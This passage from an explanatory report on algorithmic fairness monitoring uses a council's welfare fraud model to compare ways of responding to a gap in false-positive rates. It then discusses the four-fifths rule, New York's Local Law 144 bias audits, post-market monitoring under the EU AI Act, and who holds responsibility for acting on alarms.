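| Honest claimants wrongly flagged in group B | 126 (7%) | 144 (8%) |
| Gap in false positive rates | 3 points | 6 points |

The council could weigh the fairness gap against accuracy, but it would have to decide how much accuracy a point of gap is worth. If it counts each extra point of gap as half a point of lost accuracy, the retrained model's 3-point increase in the gap counts as a loss of 1.5 points. That is less than the 2 points of accuracy the model gains, so the council adopts it. If the council counts each point of gap as more than two thirds of a point of accuracy, it keeps the old model. There is a good case for adoption, since the retrained model wrongly flags 126 fewer honest people and misses 74 fewer frauds. But on this approach a large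 enough gain in accuracy could justify any gap, and the 18 additional people flagged in group B get nothing in return.

If the council sets a limit of 5 points on the gap between the groups' rates, it rejects the retrained model, however accurate that model is. Limits suit duties that an operator can't offset with gains elsewhere, such as a legal ban on discrimination. They are also harder to argue away when a deadline is near. But here the council would keep a model that wrongly flags more people overall. The same limit would also rule out a model that left group B's rate at 7% and cut group A's to 1%, even though neither group would be worse off.

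If a gap of 5 points triggers an inquiry, the council keeps the old model running while staff read the 144 files from group B. Suppose they find that in 60 of them the model counted several households at one address as one, an error that doesn't affect group A. Once engineers fix it, the model wrongly flags 84 people in group B, or 4.7%. The gap falls to 2.7 points, and the council adopts the corrected version.

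The same readings can therefore lead the council to adopt the model, reject it or repair it first. An inquiry seems the best default response to a fairness gap, because the cause may be harmless or easy to fix. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) similarly describes the results of its hiring audit as "evidence for a person, not a verdict".

An inquiry delays the retrained model, and if the council handles 10,000 such claims a year, each month of delay means wrongly flagging about ten more people than that model would have. Staff may find nothing to repair, and then the council still has to choose between weighing the gap and forbidding it. A team that wants its new model released may also be too quick to accept a harmless explanation. The council could guard against this by setting a deadline for the inquiry and keeping the new model out of use until someone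 outside the team approves it.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for a disparity comes from US employment guidance. In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which compare each group's selection rate with that of the most successful group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

A ratio of selection rates below four fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact". If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.7. The employer may then have to show that its selection procedure is job-related, so the rule prompts an inquiry. There is no mathematical reason to prefer 0.8 to 0.75 or 0.9.

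| Case | Group A | Group B | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer | selects 5,000 of 10,000 | selects 4,100 of 10,000 | 0.82 | passes |
| Small employer | selects 5 of 10 | selects 3 of 10 | 0.60 | fails |
| Council's retrained model | leaves alone 98% of honest claimants | leaves alone 92% of honest claimants | 0.94 | passes |

The large employer passes even though it selects 900 fewer people from group B, a difference that chance is very unlikely to produce. The small employer fails because of two people. With two groups of ten, the ratio would fall below 0.8 more than half the time even if everyone had the same 50% chance of selection.

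The council passes easily even though its model wrongly flags group B at four times the rate of group A. The ratio doesn't show this because it compares rates of the favourable outcome, which is common in both groups. Dividing the smaller rate of wrongful flags by the larger would give 0.25.

The Guidelines partly allow for the employers' cases. Agencies may act on a smaller difference if it is both statistically and practically significant, and may disregard a larger one based on small numbers. A dashboard that turns red at 0.79 and green at 0.81 omits these qualifications.

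### New York's published ratios

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers to publish impact ratios for automated employment decision tools but doesn't set a ratio at which they must stop using a tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, which took effect in July 2023. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) explains that an employer may not use such a tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

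An independent auditor calculates the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave the auditor to interpret the results. The ACLU of Florida calls the published audits incomplete evaluations of bias, although some news coverage described the law as making employers prove that their software isn't sexist or racist.

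For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can miss large differences. Suppose the lower half of each of two equal groups scores 40, the upper half of group A scores 90 and the upper half of group B scores 60. Half of each group is above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is a perfect 1.0. But an employer that interviews only people who score above 80 would interview half of group A and nobody from group B.

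Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates under the law. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law applies when an employer relies only on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer that gives a tool's score the same weight as an interview can therefore argue that it doesn't have to publish anything.

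Almost all the audits in *Null Compliance* showed ratios above 0.8, but employers with worse results may have kept them private, so the published audits can't reliably show how many tools fall below that threshold. In Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers reason that publishing evidence of discrimination could invite lawsuits, so a lawyer may advise an employer that ignoring the law is less risky.

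*Auditing Work* (2024) concluded from interviews with 16 experts and practitioners that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reached a similar conclusion about the law's enforcement. DLA Piper reports that DCWP had reviewed 32 published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same 32. DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

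### What EU law requires after sale

The EU's AI Act also requires monitoring without setting a numerical threshold. Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which is what performance metrics usually measure. The data must also allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, which cover bias and human oversight as well as accuracy. A provider that tracked only accuracy would therefore probably not comply.

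Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires action after certain events rather than at certain metric readings. According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, providers have up to 15 days to report a serious incident after they or, where applicable, the deployer become aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so illegal discrimination could qualify. A reasonable likelihood that the system caused the incident is enough to require a report.

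Each provider must base its monitoring on a written plan. The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for this plan, including a list of required elements, by 2 February 2026. The AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, replaced that requirement with guidance, which the Commission must adopt by 2 September 2027 and which will include a voluntary template. According to the Omnibus's recitals, the EU should impose uniform conditions only where strictly necessary, and providers need flexibility to suit their own organisations. That flexibility will make it harder for regulators to compare providers, since each can choose its own indicators and thresholds.

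Sources differ on when these duties begin. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives two dates for the high-risk rules:

- 2 December 2027 for systems in areas listed in Annex III, such as employment and access to essential services
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are, or are safety components of, products regulated under the laws in Annex I

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a policy tracker, says that Article 72 has applied to product-related systems since 2 August 2026. According to the official text, the Omnibus postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which classify systems as high-risk and set the requirements for them. Article 72 is in another chapter, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 applies to it.

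The tracker therefore seems right about the formal date, but the duty has little practical effect yet. The rules that make a system high-risk don't apply until the later dates. Article 111 also exempts systems already on the market by then, unless their designs change significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, so a city that never redesigns its existing welfare model could have until then.

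### Who acts on an alarm

Neither New York's law nor Article 72 specifies who inside an organisation must respond to a bad reading. Mäntymäki and colleagues include accountability and ownership among the eight parts of their framework for governing AI systems. They developed it with companies and tested it with a large Finnish financial firm. Such a test can show that staff can use a framework, but not that fewer people are wronged as a result.

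At the council, one named official could be responsible for the false positive gap, with a deputy to cover her absences. She should not report to the manager whose targets depend on the fraud model, because he would have a reason to close her alarms. The model's engineers could explain a reading to her, but only she could decide that it needed no further action.

New York's experience shows that separating the two roles isn't enough. DCWP was independent of the employers it supervised and still found only one problem where the Comptroller's staff found at least 17. According to DLA Piper, DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Some of the 17 may not be violations, but the difference is large enough to support having a second person review the same material.

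The official should also read individual cases, including some chosen at random from months without an alarm, so that she doesn't rely on the indicator alone to decide where to look. Ten files a month are too few to establish a rate, but she can find in them a type of mistake that no indicator covers, such as a letter that accuses a claimant of lying.

Affected people need a way to raise an alarm themselves. A letter about an investigation could state the facts that prompted it and give a phone number for someone who can correct the record and restore payments. The council should test the number by calling it, as the Comptroller's staff did. Complaints should also go to the official responsible for the indicator, because ten similar complaints may justify an inquiry before the monthly figure changes.

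Finally, someone must be able to stop the system. The Amsterdam pilot ended because the politician responsible could see the results and had the authority to act on them. OpenAI's commitment to block launches on qualitative signals would allow testers' unease to stop a launch, if managers honour it. Neither case shows how often such powers prevent harm. An organisation also needs another way to do the system's work. Amsterdam still had caseworkers who could review applications, but a council that had dismissed its investigators would find it much harder to switch its model off.
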